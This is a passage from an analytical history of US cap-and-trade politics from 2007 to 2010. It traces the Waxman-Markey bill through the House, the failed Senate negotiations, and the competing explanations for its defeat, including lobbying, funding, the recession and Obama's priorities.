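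Brulle, who credited the film with raising concern, gives Gore a more favorable role. In a 2012 PBS Frontline interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle*, he used Gore and the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh as examples of elite cues. In his account, each man's followers believe him. Brulle does not describe anyone becoming a skeptic out of dislike for Gore, but an index without a party breakdown could not have shown whether that happened.

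The timing suggests that *An Inconvenient Truth* did not start the divide. The gap between the parties was already 25 points in March 2006, ten weeks before the film opened, and it was 24 points a year later, after the Oscars. Over that year Republicans became slightly more likely to think that warming had begun, whereas a quick reaction against the film would have lowered the Republican figure.

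Polls taken around the film's release cannot rule out that Gore himself helped divide the parties, because he had by then been a prominent Democratic voice on warming for well over a decade. But Republican belief was 47 percent in 1998 and 49 percent in 2001, which gives no sign that Republicans reacted against him during his last years as vice president and his run for president. Belief did grow among Democrats during his years of prominence, and they may well have been following his lead.

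Republicans' views fell 11 of the 17 points between March 2008 and March 2009. During those twelve months, Barack Obama won the presidency and promised a cap on emissions, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress. The timing fits Merkley and Stecula's theory that Republicans reacted against Democratic leaders better than it fits a theory about Gore alone, although the financial crisis happened in the same period. Gore's film may have helped to make warming a Democratic cause in Republicans' minds, so that they reacted more strongly once Democrats had power, but nobody has found a way to test this.

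The parties were also moving apart on many other issues. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle 2011), a commentary on McCright and Dunlap's results, ties the climate split to a broader polarization of American politics. Guber found that Republicans and Democrats had also divided over rainforests and air pollution, which a film about carbon dioxide would not explain. A less famous Democrat in Gore's place would probably have met much of the same resistance.

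A Republican messenger might have been more persuasive. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Attributing it to Republican or military leaders could make it more effective. John McCain was the obvious choice, since he had sponsored two cap-and-trade bills and still endorsed the idea in 2008. But from 2007 to 2009 his League of Conservation Voters scores were even lower than those of his party's leaders in Congress.

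## The Waxman-Markey bill from the House to its end in the Senate, 2007 to 2010

In January 2007 the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a group of large companies and environmental organizations, asked Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions. By 2009 its members included General Electric, General Motors, ConocoPhillips, DuPont and the utility Duke Energy, according to a Washington Post article that Earth Equity News (2009) reposted. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the World Resources Institute were also members. DuPont had changed sides; one of its executives had spoken for the Global Climate Coalition at that group's first hearing in Congress.

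The companies had a practical reason to want a law. In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. If Congress did nothing, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would probably regulate the gases, and the companies would have less say in the rules.

### The Lieberman-Warner vote

The Senate had not voted on a cap since 2005. In October 2007 Joseph Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to cut covered emissions by about a fifth by 2020. It reached the floor in June 2008, when gasoline cost about $4 a gallon. Snow (2008), in *Lieberman-Warner cloture vote falls short; bill pulled*, reports that senators agreed 74 to 14 to take up the bill. Republicans then asked for at least 30 hours of debate before any amendments, and later asked for all 500-odd pages of the bill to be read aloud. Harry Reid used a procedure that limits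 amendments and filed for cloture. On June 6 the motion got 48 votes to 36, 12 short of the 60 it needed, and Democrats withdrew the bill.

Six absent senators, including Barack Obama and John McCain, said they would have voted for cloture, so the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming* counts 54 supporters. That was the most support a cap had yet received, and President Bush, who had threatened a veto, was about to leave office. But ten Democrats, several of whom had voted for cloture, wrote to their leaders that they could not support the bill itself as it stood, so fewer than 54 senators were ready to pass it.

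### The USCAP bargain

USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) came out on January 15, five days before Obama's inauguration. Twenty-six companies and five environmental groups endorsed it. The environmental groups got steep targets that would cut emissions to 58 percent of their 2005 level by 2030 and 20 percent by 2050. For 2020 the members agreed only on a range of 80 to 86 percent, and each could lobby for its preferred number within that range.

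The companies got two provisions that would make the targets cheaper to meet. Congress would give away many of the allowances at first and phase out the free allowances over time. Firms could also use up to two billion tons of offsets a year, and a new board could raise the limit to three billion. USCAP acknowledged that if Congress allowed fewer offsets, it would need weaker targets to keep costs about the same.

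USCAP also wanted the United States to act without waiting for other countries, the opposite of the position the Senate had taken by a vote of 95 to 0 in 1997.

Some environmentalists disliked the deal from the start. Handley (2009), who worked for the Carbon Tax Center, collected their reactions. Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought it was weak and too favorable to coal. Greenpeace likened the chief executives to criminals seeking a plea bargain.

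### What the House bill contained

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the American Clean Energy and Security Act on May 15, 2009. The committee approved it six days later by 33 to 25. The Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) describes the version the House passed. The cap would have started in 2012 and, by 2016, covered the sources of 84.5 percent of the country's emissions. Covered emissions would have had to fall 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. The 2020 target was within USCAP's range, and the 2050 target was slightly stricter than USCAP's.

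The table shows how the bill divided the allowances, or the money from selling them, in an early year and a later one.

| Recipient or purpose | 2016 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity companies, mostly local distributors | 35.5% | 0 |
| Natural gas distributors | 9% | 0 |
| Users of heating oil | 1.5% | 0 |
| Industries with foreign competitors | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Oil refiners | 2.25% | 0 |
| Carmakers | 3% | 0 |
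| Capturing and storing carbon | 1.75% | 5% |
| State energy efficiency programs | 7.1% | 5% |
| Protecting forests abroad | 5% | 3% |
| Low-income households | 15% | 15% |
| Rebates to households generally | 0 | 30% |
| Sold in earlier years | 0 | 17% |
| Everything else | 6.5% | about 18% |

Under the bill, the government would have auctioned 16.5 percent of the allowances in 2016 and 65 percent in 2030. Obama had campaigned on auctioning all of them from the beginning.

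The bill required distributors, the local companies that deliver power and gas to homes and businesses, to use their free allowances to hold down customers' bills. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Distribution of Allowances under the American Clean Energy and Security Act (Waxman-Markey)* (2009) therefore calculated that 58 percent of the allowances' value would go to consumers between 2012 and 2050. The center, a member of USCAP, used a generous definition of consumers that included shops and factories. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures for 2020, about two-thirds of the value that went through distributors would have helped business customers rather than households.

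Holding down electricity bills also had a drawback. If a distributor did it by charging less per unit of power, it would undo some of the price increase that the budget office thought a cap needed, and more of the emissions cuts would have to come from elsewhere.

The bill allowed two billion tons of offsets a year, half from the United States and half from abroad. That was about twice the cut it required. The country emitted about 7.2 billion tons in 2005, so a 17 percent cut in the covered share comes to roughly one billion. In theory, firms could have met the 2020 cap without reducing their own emissions, if enough cheap offsets existed. Three studies, one by the budget office, found that offsets would halve the price of an allowance.

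The World Resources Institute was more optimistic, estimating that the cap and the bill's other provisions together could cut net emissions by 28 to 33 percent by 2020. Much of that cut depended on projects to save tropical forests, which are hard to check for the same reason as the farmer's trees.

Two other provisions mattered in the debate. The first would have required large electricity suppliers to meet 20 percent of demand from renewable sources and energy savings by 2020, with savings making up no more than a quarter of that share. The second addressed the old complaint that American factories would lose business to countries without a cap. It would have required importers of steel and other energy-intensive goods from those countries to submit special allowances at the border, much like paying a tariff. The Congressional Research Service doubted that officials could run such a scheme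 and thought it might cause serious trouble under world trade rules.

### A postage stamp a day

On June 19, a week before the House voted, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap would cost the average household $175 in 2020. *The Estimated Costs to Households From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009) starts from $890 in costs per household, mostly through higher prices. Of this, $740 was for allowances, $110 for offsets and only $40 for the work of cutting emissions.

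Most of the $740 was the value of the allowances changing hands, as in the example of the two power plants, and households would get that value back as rebates, smaller bills, wages and investment profits. They would not get back $175, which consisted of $65 paid for foreign offsets, $50 in allowance value spent abroad, $40 for cutting emissions and $20 for producing offsets at home.

The burden would have varied by income. The poorest fifth of households would have gained about $40 a year, while the next fifth would have lost $40, the middle fifth $235, the fourth fifth $340 and the richest fifth $245.

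Markey said the cost was about a postage stamp a day, and PolitiFact found the figure accurate to within four cents. EPA's estimates were lower, at $49 to $61 per household in 2020 and no more than $174 in 2050, according to a comparison by the Pew Center, which later became C2ES (C2ES, 2009).

Opponents used much larger figures. House Republicans spoke of about $3,100 per household, which they reached by dividing the allowance revenue in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by the number of households. John Reilly, who co-wrote the study, protested that this treated the revenue as if it had vanished. Opponents made similar use of the budget office's June 5 report, which the Oil & Gas Journal's *CBO puts average cap-and-trade costs per household at $175 in 2020* (2009) summarized as $846 billion in new taxes. That total included the value of free allowances, which the office also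 counted as spending, so most of it cancelled out.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had a better objection, that the budget office had done an accounting exercise and left out the loss of economic output. Heritage estimated that loss at an average of nearly $3,000 a year for a family of four through 2035. The budget office did expect the bill to reduce output, by between a quarter and three quarters of a percent in 2020 and by between 1 and 3.5 percent in 2050, when it expected the economy to be about two and a half times its 2009 size. The $175 also left out the costs of the transition, and the office warned that unemployment would fall on relatively few households and their communities.

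The $175 figure was a reasonable estimate for one early year, when the cap was still fairly loose, and the $3,100 figure was a mistake. But the supporters' figure was still hard to use in an argument, because anyone defending it had to explain why $715 of an $890 cost didn't count.

### Getting to 219

Waxman and Markey's first draft, in March, proposed a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the coalfields of southwestern Virginia, bargained on behalf of coal-burning utilities. The utilities got free allowances and about $1 billion a year for carbon capture research, and the target dropped to 17 percent. Gene Green of Houston got allowances for refiners. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, predicted that the sponsors would promise more allowances than they had. The sponsors' aides replied that the shares added up to exactly 100 percent, with 85 percent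 of the allowances free in the first year, according to Scientific American's *How Should the U.S. Apportion the Right to Pollute?*

Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Agriculture Committee, then objected on behalf of farm states to letting EPA decide which farm projects could earn offsets. An amendment adopted on the day of the vote gave that job to the Department of Agriculture, which farmers trusted more. The cap did not cover farmers' own emissions, so they could earn money from the program without any obligation under it.

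Boucher and Peterson both voted for the bill, but Ryan Lizza's New Yorker article *As the World Burns* (2010) reports that the deals with coal and farm members brought only limited support, and that several members broke promises to Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Ciro Rodriguez of Texas hurried in, voted no and ran out while one of Pelosi's vote counters chased him, shouting his name.

The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. John Boehner, the Republican leader, had delayed the vote with a long speech. Talking Points Memo reported that at least one Democrat voted yes and then got permission to switch to no once the bill had enough votes to pass.

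The presidential vote in House Democrats' districts had the most influence on how they voted on the bill. Facing South's *Power Politics* (2009), citing a National Journal count, reports that 29 of the 49 Democrats from districts McCain had carried voted no. That leaves 15 opponents among the 200 or so Democrats from districts Obama had carried. Coal mattered less. The New Republic's *Analyzing The House Vote On Waxman-markey* reports that 30 of 121 Democrats voted no in states that made at least 40 percent of their power from coal. That is one in four, compared with about one in ten Democrats from other states. The two influences overlap, since many coal districts had voted for McCain.

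A few Democrats, including Dennis Kucinich of Ohio and Pete Stark of California, voted no because they thought the bill too weak. Stark objected particularly to its treatment of coal, according to Daily Kos. Greenpeace opposed the bill the day before the vote. James Hansen also opposed it, because he wanted a carbon fee with the proceeds going to households. The Breakthrough Institute's *Climate Bill Analysis, Part 1* calculated that the bill would give polluters nearly five times as much as clean energy, which would receive about $9 billion a year if allowances sold for $15. The ratio seems to count the distributors' allowances as gifts to polluters, though the bill required distributors to use them for customers' benefit.

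The sponsors had made large concessions to win support, as critics said. But most of the 44 Democrats who voted against the bill represented districts where a stronger one would have been harder to defend. Satisfying Kucinich and Stark would have gained two votes and risked losing those of Boucher, Peterson and their allies.

The House vote was a bad sign for the bill in the Senate. Just over half of the yes votes came from the Northeast and the Pacific coast, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anatomy of the House cap-and-trade roll call*. Those 14 states have many House members but only 28 senators. Government Executive's *Rolling the Dice* (2009) also suggested that votes like this one could cost more Democrats their seats in 2010. Frank Kratovil, a first-term Democrat, had voted yes although 59 percent of voters in his eastern Maryland district had chosen McCain.

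### The summer of 2009

Members of Congress faced angry town hall meetings at home that summer. Conservative activists had begun the Tea Party protests in February against bank bailouts and government spending, and by August they were filling the meetings and shouting at their representatives. Most of the anger was about Obama's health care plan, but the climate bill, which opponents called "cap and tax", also came up at many of them.

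Some of the protest had corporate help. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, organized rallies that August under the name Energy Citizens, starting in Houston. Greenpeace obtained a memo in which the institute's president asked member companies to send employees. Around the same time, a lobbying firm working for a coal group admitted that one of its employees had forged letters to a Virginia congressman opposing the bill in the name of local organizations, including a branch of the NAACP. But the Tea Party also had plenty of supporters who wanted lower taxes and didn't work for oil companies. Unlike lobbyists, its activists could threaten Republicans by running against them in primaries.

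McCain had the longest record of supporting a cap of any Republican, and Lizza reports that he and Lieberman had nearly finished a new cap-and-trade bill in January 2009. Then J. D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host and former congressman, said he might challenge McCain for his Senate seat. By the end of February, before the House had a bill, McCain had backed out. When the House passed its bill, he called it a "1400 page monstrosity" on Twitter.

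### Kerry-Boxer, and then Graham

Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, chaired the Senate's environment committee. She and John Kerry introduced a bill on September 30, 2009, that closely resembled the House's, with a slightly steeper emissions cut of 20 percent by 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009) notes that the two bills treated EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases differently, and Boxer and Kerry's would have left the agency more of it. Republicans boycotted the committee's sessions. Democrats approved the bill without them on November 5, by 11 to 1, with Max Baucus of Montana voting no, but it went no further.

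Kerry had spent months looking for a Republican to join him and Boxer, and found none. Lieberman's office suggested Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had grown up near a nuclear plant. Graham's aide had told Lieberman's aide that Graham would have backed the 2007 bill if it had done more for nuclear power. Kerry and Graham announced their partnership in The New York Times on October 11. Graham wanted help for the nuclear industry, more oil drilling and an end to EPA's authority over greenhouse gases, and Kerry reluctantly agreed to all three. At a town hall in Greenville on October 12, one man told Graham he had made a pact with the devil, and another called him a traitor.

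Graham then asked Lieberman to join them. Later that month Fred Krupp, president of the Environmental Defense Fund, explained the science and the policy to Graham over a three-hour dinner. Krupp told him that environmentalists would be flexible on nearly everything if the bill kept the 17 percent cut. Obama took the same target to the climate summit in Copenhagen that December. Graham received donations as well as abuse. Utility companies' political committees, which had given him nothing in 2009, gave him $49,000 in the first three months of 2010.

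Lieberman needed one Republican for every Democrat he lost, and he expected to lose several. When he visited Evan Bayh of Indiana, Bayh held up a map showing how much of each state's electricity came from coal. Indiana's share was 94 percent. Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas wanted protection for a refiner in her state.

The Democratic caucus had 60 votes until January 19, 2010, when Scott Brown, a Republican, won Ted Kennedy's former Massachusetts seat. This gave Republicans the 41 votes they needed to filibuster on their own. The loss hurt the health care bill more than the climate bill, because Democrats had united behind health care in December but had never united behind a cap, so Kerry and his partners had always needed Republican votes.

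Kerry, Graham and Lieberman got very little from the Republican senators they approached. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska proposed opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling, which even Graham opposed. George LeMieux of Florida told them privately that he sympathized but could not say so publicly, because the governor who had appointed him was running against a Tea Party favorite. Olympia Snowe of Maine kept adding requests without promising her vote. Susan Collins, also of Maine, had her own bill with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, which would have capped emissions and paid the revenue to taxpayers. The three senators thought that bill unworkable and hoped to win Collins over by borrowing one of its provisions and quietly removing it later, but she never joined them.

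### The industries

In early 2010 the three senators turned to the companies, expecting Republicans to follow their backers, and had much more success. On January 20 Tom Donohue, the president of the United States Chamber of Commerce, agreed to work with them in exchange for a ban on EPA regulation, and his lobbyists helped draft that part of the bill. T. Boone Pickens, a Texas billionaire who had helped pay for advertisements attacking Kerry's war record in the 2004 presidential campaign, got tax breaks for vehicles that run on natural gas.

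Negotiating with the oil industry was more difficult. Under the House bill, oil companies would have had to buy allowances for the emissions from their customers' cars. Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips preferred to pay a fee on each gallon, linked to the average carbon price over the previous three months. The senators offered them this "linked fee" if the American Petroleum Institute ran no advertisements about the bill, did not lobby on it and did not use the word "tax" for about six weeks after the bill came out. White House officials and many environmentalists thought the fee was a terrible idea because opponents would call it a gas tax. Kerry worried that Democrats could lose their majority over it.

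By Lizza's account, the White House meanwhile gave away three things that the senators had planned to trade for votes, which left Graham with almost nothing to offer other Republicans. Obama's February budget included $54.5 billion in loan guarantees for nuclear plants. Later that month the EPA promised eight moderate Democrats that it would not regulate carbon before 2011. On March 31 Obama opened large areas off the East Coast, in the Gulf of Mexico and in the Arctic to drilling, without telling the senators beforehand.

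In early April an official at the Congressional Budget Office told Kerry that its economists would describe the linked fee as a tax. The senators dropped it, and the refiners agreed instead to buy allowances from the government at a stable price, which would have cost drivers the same.

Fox News ran the story anyway on April 15, with its White House correspondent, Major Garrett, citing senior officials who said that Obama opposed a plan by Graham to raise gasoline taxes. The article and its two updates used the word "tax" 34 times. The fee had not been Graham's idea, and it was no longer in the bill. Graham had warned his partners months earlier that Fox could ruin the effort once it started paying attention. He was furious that the story had come from the White House. Within days a group founded by Newt Gingrich, which had received large donations from coal and utility interests, was urging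 South Carolinians to call Graham's office about the "gas tax bill".

### Five Republicans, or one

On April 20 the three senators met Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, who did not want to spend effort on a bill without 60 votes. Kerry told him that five Republicans were ready to vote for it: Graham, Collins, Snowe, Brown and LeMieux. The rest of Lizza's article suggests that this was wishful. LeMieux had already said he couldn't publicly support the bill, Snowe and Collins had never agreed to support it, and Lizza reports no promise from Brown. Only Graham had committed himself, and Democrats had 59 votes at most.

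This affects how much blame the White House deserves. Lizza's subtitle calls the episode the best chance Obama and the Senate had to deal with climate change, and much of his detail comes from the senators' aides, who felt the White House had betrayed them. Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010), however, concludes from the same article that only a miracle could have got the bill through the Senate. This view fits the vote count better. The White House did make mistakes, but they probably helped to lose one Republican, not the five on Kerry's list.

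That evening the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. It sank on April 22, the same day the senators met the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for the large utilities. The utilities already had free allowances through 2030 and a ceiling on the price of carbon. They asked for another billion dollars' worth of allowances and a delay in the program's start from 2012 to 2015. In return for a promised statement of support, the senators agreed to nearly all of it within minutes, dismaying their staff.

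Graham had also asked for $8 billion for highways to placate truckers who had heard about the gas tax, and Lieberman's staff found the money in a spreadsheet.

Then Reid said he wanted to pass immigration reform before the climate bill, although nobody had written an immigration bill. He faced a hard election in Nevada, where immigration activists were influential. Graham withdrew on Saturday, April 24, two days before the planned press conference. In public he blamed immigration, but his legislative director gave another reason in a note to Lieberman's office, that Reid would not publicly defend the new arrangement with the refiners. Reid's staff had suspected that Republicans were trying to trick him into endorsing a gas tax.

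### The last three months

Kerry and Lieberman published the bill without Graham on May 12. It offered utilities more than the House bill had. According to Brookings (2010), electricity distributors would have received 51 percent of the allowances' value from 2013 to 2015, then 35 percent until 2025, and nothing from 2030.

The bill would also have expanded offshore drilling, and by then newspapers were printing photographs of birds covered in oil from a spill. Some environmentalists hoped the spill would revive interest in a climate law, but Kerry and Lieberman had to defend a drilling provision they had included to please Republicans, and no Republican supported the bill.

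On June 10 the Senate rejected, 47 to 53, a motion by Murkowski to strip EPA of its authority over greenhouse gases. All 41 Republicans, including the five on Kerry's list, and six Democrats voted for it. A senator could vote for the motion because he or she preferred a law to EPA regulation, so the 47 were not necessarily all opposed to a cap, but the vote does show how far the sponsors were from 60.

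Obama said in early June that the votes might not be there yet but that he intended to find them, though Lizza saw little sign that he tried. The effort would have gained him little with the public, since Americans had ranked climate change last of 21 issues in a January Pew Research Center poll.

Kerry and Lieberman finally cut the bill down to cover only power companies. The Edison Electric Institute then wanted more free allowances and relief from rules on other pollutants, such as mercury. Kerry would not discuss mercury, but he suggested giving the utilities more time and requiring a smaller emissions cut. That opened the 17 percent target to negotiation, after the sponsors had made many concessions to protect it. Snowe was willing to talk about the smaller bill but asked the two senators not to tell reporters.

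On July 22, 2010, a week after BP capped the well, Reid announced that he didn't have the votes for a cap and would not bring one to the floor. He proposed a much smaller bill on oil spills and energy efficiency, without a renewable electricity standard. Republicans and some oil-state Democrats objected to its spill liability rules, and the Senate went home in August without voting on it.

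## Why the bill failed: the explanations offered since 2010

A few days after Reid gave up on a cap in July 2010, Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council published his explanation on the group's blog. He blamed Republican leaders for obstruction and Obama for putting health care ahead of climate. He also thought that USCAP, to which his group belonged, should have brought more companies into the bargaining. Greenpeace and other groups to his left thought USCAP had already conceded far too much to companies. Advocates of clean energy research had never been convinced that a cap would work. Skocpol reviewed these accounts and noticed that each player tended to blame the others and recommend whatever it had favored all along. David Roberts, who had followed the bill for years at Grist, agreed and added that she was as prone to this as anyone.

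One way to test each explanation is to ask whether it would also have stopped Obama's health care law, which he signed four months before Reid gave up on the cap. The same Congress passed that law during the same recession, and Tea Party protesters attacked both bills at the same town halls. An obstacle that both bills faced cannot by itself explain why only one failed. With only two bills to compare, this test is better at weakening explanations than at proving one.

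### What lobbying did to the odds

The economist Kyle Meng writes in *Learning from past climate policy failures* that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the House bill and its Senate successors, roughly 14 percent of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010. In 2019 he and Ashwin Rode published what they believe was the first estimate of how much lobbying against climate policy costs society. They explained their method to the journalist Josh Gabbatiss for his 2019 article *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*.

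Meng and Rode first needed to know which companies the bill would have helped and which it would have hurt. Because the companies' own statements might be unreliable, they used a prediction market, where people bet on whether a cap would become law. If a bet that pays $1 sells for 40 cents, the price implies about a 40 percent chance. The price changed with the news and declined after the summer of 2009.

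Meng and Rode then compared those prices with the share prices of companies that had lobbied on the bill. If a ten-point rise in the odds of passage raised a company's shares by 1 percent more than they would otherwise have risen, certain passage would be worth about 10 percent of the company's value. If the shares fell when the odds rose, investors expected the company to lose from the bill. The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford. General Electric and the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, both among the biggest spenders on lobbying, were expected winners.

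An earlier paper by Meng, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, used a similar method to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. Industries that used a lot of carbon would have lost the most, and those entitled to free allowances would have done better.

Next, Meng and Rode took each company's spending from the lobbying reports filed with Congress. How much a company spent was related to how much the bill was expected to change its value. To get from spending to the odds of passage, they modeled lobbying as a contest in which each company spends money to push the odds its way. Each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, according to emLab, Meng's research group. How much a company spends depends on how much it has at stake and how much its money changes the odds. Because the researchers had measures of the stakes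 and the spending, a model of this kind let them infer how effective each side's spending was.

Meng and Rode concluded that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the Waxman–Markey bill had more effect per dollar than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode works, gives the bill a 55 percent chance of passage without lobbying and a 42 percent chance with it, although expected winners spent more than expected losers. Earlier research had estimated the worldwide damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Meng and Rode attributed 13 percent of that, about $60 billion, to lobbying.

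Gabbatiss and *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) both describe lobbying as reducing the bill's chance of passage by 13 percent. The drop was 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent, which is a reduction of nearly a quarter.

Meng and Rode suggested that the losers were more effective because they were better at organizing, at finding out what the bill would do to them, or at lobbying on related issues. They could not tell from the data which of these mattered. The rules of Congress may also have helped the losers. A bill has to get through committee, the floor of both chambers and the final negotiations, and its opponents need to win at only one of these stages.

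### How far to trust the 13 points

Nobody can observe how the Senate would have behaved without lobbyists, so the 13-point estimate depends heavily on the model's assumption that companies knew what their lobbying would achieve and spent accordingly.

The method also sorts companies by what investors expected rather than by what their lobbyists asked for. A company that expected to lose might have lobbied for more free allowances instead of trying to defeat the bill. The electric utilities did this for most of 2009 and 2010.

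The estimate covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out lobbying by privately owned firms and by trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute. Skocpol points out that a company in USCAP could help write the bill while belonging to an association that lobbied against it. Some companies expected to gain from the bill may therefore have funded lobbying on both sides. Lobbying reports also leave out advertising, rallies and the work of think tanks.

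The odds look too high. Bettors could not see senators' private vote counts, and by the spring of 2010 only one Republican had committed to a bill that needed at least one Republican vote and probably several. If the real chance was much lower than 42 percent, lobbying may still have reduced it, but by an unknown amount.

Even if the figures are right, lobbying probably did not defeat the bill. Out of 100 such bills, 45 would fail without lobbying and 58 with it, so lobbying would account for 13 of the 58 failures, or fewer than one in four.

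Meng and Rode suggest that Congress could improve a bill's chances by giving free allowances to the companies most likely to fight it, though they acknowledge that this could be unpopular. The climate bill's sponsors had already tried a similar but less targeted approach. By April 2010 their deals with industry had not won them another Republican vote, but the deals fell apart before anyone could see whether the companies would keep their side. Senators such as George LeMieux were also worried about primary voters, and free allowances for a utility would not have eased that worry.

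Lobbying also does little to explain why the climate bill failed while health reform passed. Skocpol notes that powerful interest groups fought hard against both bills, and that the sponsors of both tried to reduce industry opposition with concessions, offering revenue to insurers and hospitals in one case and allowances to utilities and refiners in the other. Lobbying probably made the cap less likely to pass, but the Senate might well have rejected it anyway.

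### Nisbet and the money on each side

In the spring of 2011, with a grant from the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Matthew Nisbet of American University published *Climate Shift*, a report on why the campaign had failed. He claimed that the environmental groups behind the bill had enough money to compete fully with its conservative opponents. If so, environmentalists could not blame their defeat on their opponents' wealth. Critics attacked the claim at once, and Skocpol describes it as "widely criticized and partially debunked".

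She thinks Nisbet made mistakes and considerably overstated the reformers' resources, and that the opponents had far more money. But she accepts that the cap-and-trade campaign was probably better funded than any earlier campaign for an environmental law. Foundations had pooled more than $1.1 billion over five years for ClimateWorks, a new organization fighting climate change around the world, and a cap on American emissions was among its priorities.

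Robert Brulle estimated in 2018 that about 4 percent of all federal lobbying spending from 2000 to 2016 concerned climate. According to Gabbatiss, he found that fossil fuel, transport and utility companies had "dwarfed" environmental groups and renewable energy firms in lobbying spending. Meng and Rode found that the bill's expected winners spent at least as much as its expected losers. These findings can both be right because Brulle grouped companies by industry, while Meng and Rode grouped them by how the bill would affect their share prices. A utility that Brulle grouped with fossil fuel companies may be a winner in Meng and Rode's analysis.

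These counts do little to help Nisbet, since he was counting the money of environmental groups, not of companies lobbying for a bill that suited them. But they make it harder to argue that the opponents simply outspent everyone else. Skocpol thinks it is more useful to ask how the reformers used their money, and that Nisbet says too little about this. Nisbet recommended giving more to a second network of business leaders and universities that wanted research on clean technology, which would not have changed any senator's vote on a cap.

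### The recession

Skocpol reports that Washington environmentalists repeatedly gave her two explanations. Some said that nobody could have passed a cap in such a deep recession. Others, with more feeling, said that Obama could have passed it if he had made it his priority. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the recession ruled out a cap, it didn't matter what Obama did.

The recession did not stop the House from passing the bill in June 2009 or Congress from passing health reform nine months later. Health reform was also complicated and affected the whole economy, and polls showed the public becoming more wary of both bills. The Senate had also rejected emissions caps in 2003 and 2005, when the economy was growing.

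The recession may have hurt the climate bill more than it hurt health reform. Health reformers could argue that people afraid of losing their jobs needed insurance they could not lose. Supporters of the cap had to defend a policy that works by raising energy prices, and they chose to talk about jobs, under the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Opponents said the bill would destroy jobs, and in 2009 that was at least as easy to believe as the supporters' promise of better ones.

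Roberts thinks that if the recession had come at another time, or if there had been no filibuster, the bill would have passed and everyone would now praise USCAP's cleverness. He is right that people tend to find an outcome obvious once they know it. But the financial crisis of September 2008 also hurt the Republicans, who held the White House, weeks before an election that gave Democrats the presidency and larger majorities in Congress. Without the crisis, Obama might have had a better economy but fewer Democratic senators.

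### Obama's priorities

Environmentalists complained that Obama was passive and had left everything to Congress. Skocpol noted that supporters of health reform had made the same complaints in almost the same words. Since health reform passed, his passivity cannot fully explain why cap-and-trade failed.

She argues that Obama was following a strategy. The White House kept him out of the bargaining over a bill until its sponsors almost had a majority, and then he helped find the last votes. He did this for the House climate bill months before he did it for health reform in either chamber. An aide to Markey told the journalist Eric Pooley that the climate bill "would not have passed without the White House". When environmentalists pressed for more help in the Senate, Rahm Emanuel told them to "get me some Republicans".

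Pooley later joined the Environmental Defense Fund, and in 2012 he wrote that Obama had chosen not to move a climate bill through the Senate. Skocpol answers that no president can move a bill without the votes. Roberts agrees with her that Obama was a minor factor, but he doubts that many environmentalists thought a few more speeches would have passed the bill.

A better version of the complaint is that health reform took up much of the Senate's attention from the summer of 2009 to March 2010, by which time the elections were close. Skocpol replies that the climate bill moved faster than health reform in 2009, which is true of the House but not of the Senate. But taking up climate first in the Senate would probably not have won the Republican votes the bill lacked, since McCain, the most likely Republican supporter, had backed out by the end of February 2009.

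The White House's mistakes in 2010 may have cost the bill Graham's support, but he was one senator.

Some people also blame the death of Senator Ted Kennedy in August 2009, which cost the Democrats their sixtieth vote. Meng's *Learning from past climate policy failures* lists this among the common explanations. But Democrats had never united behind a cap, and they passed health reform without that vote.

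### A bargain with no one behind it

Skocpol argues that Republicans in Congress had moved too far right for a bipartisan deal, and that USCAP had planned for one anyway, with no organized public behind it. USCAP's leaders hoped to repeat the success of 1990 and assumed that Republicans would follow business. Health reformers, by contrast, wanted to avoid another failure like that of 1993 and 1994, when they could not mobilize supporters outside Washington.

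Her example is Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups that began organizing in 2008, before Obama's election. The table compares it with the climate campaign, using her figures.

| | Health Care for America Now | The climate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Who bargained | Unions, consumer groups and community groups | Chief executives and the heads of national environmental groups, in USCAP |
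| Price of a seat | Two staff members and $500,000 in money or other resources, with some exceptions | $100,000 a year and the chief executive's time |
| Money | $47 million over two years | $80 million to $100 million a year for Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone |
| Work outside Washington | Local groups in dozens of states, in place before 2009 | About 200 organizers in 28 states, sent after the House had voted |
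| What its members demanded | A public insurance plan open to people buying coverage | A cap, with agreed shares of free allowances |

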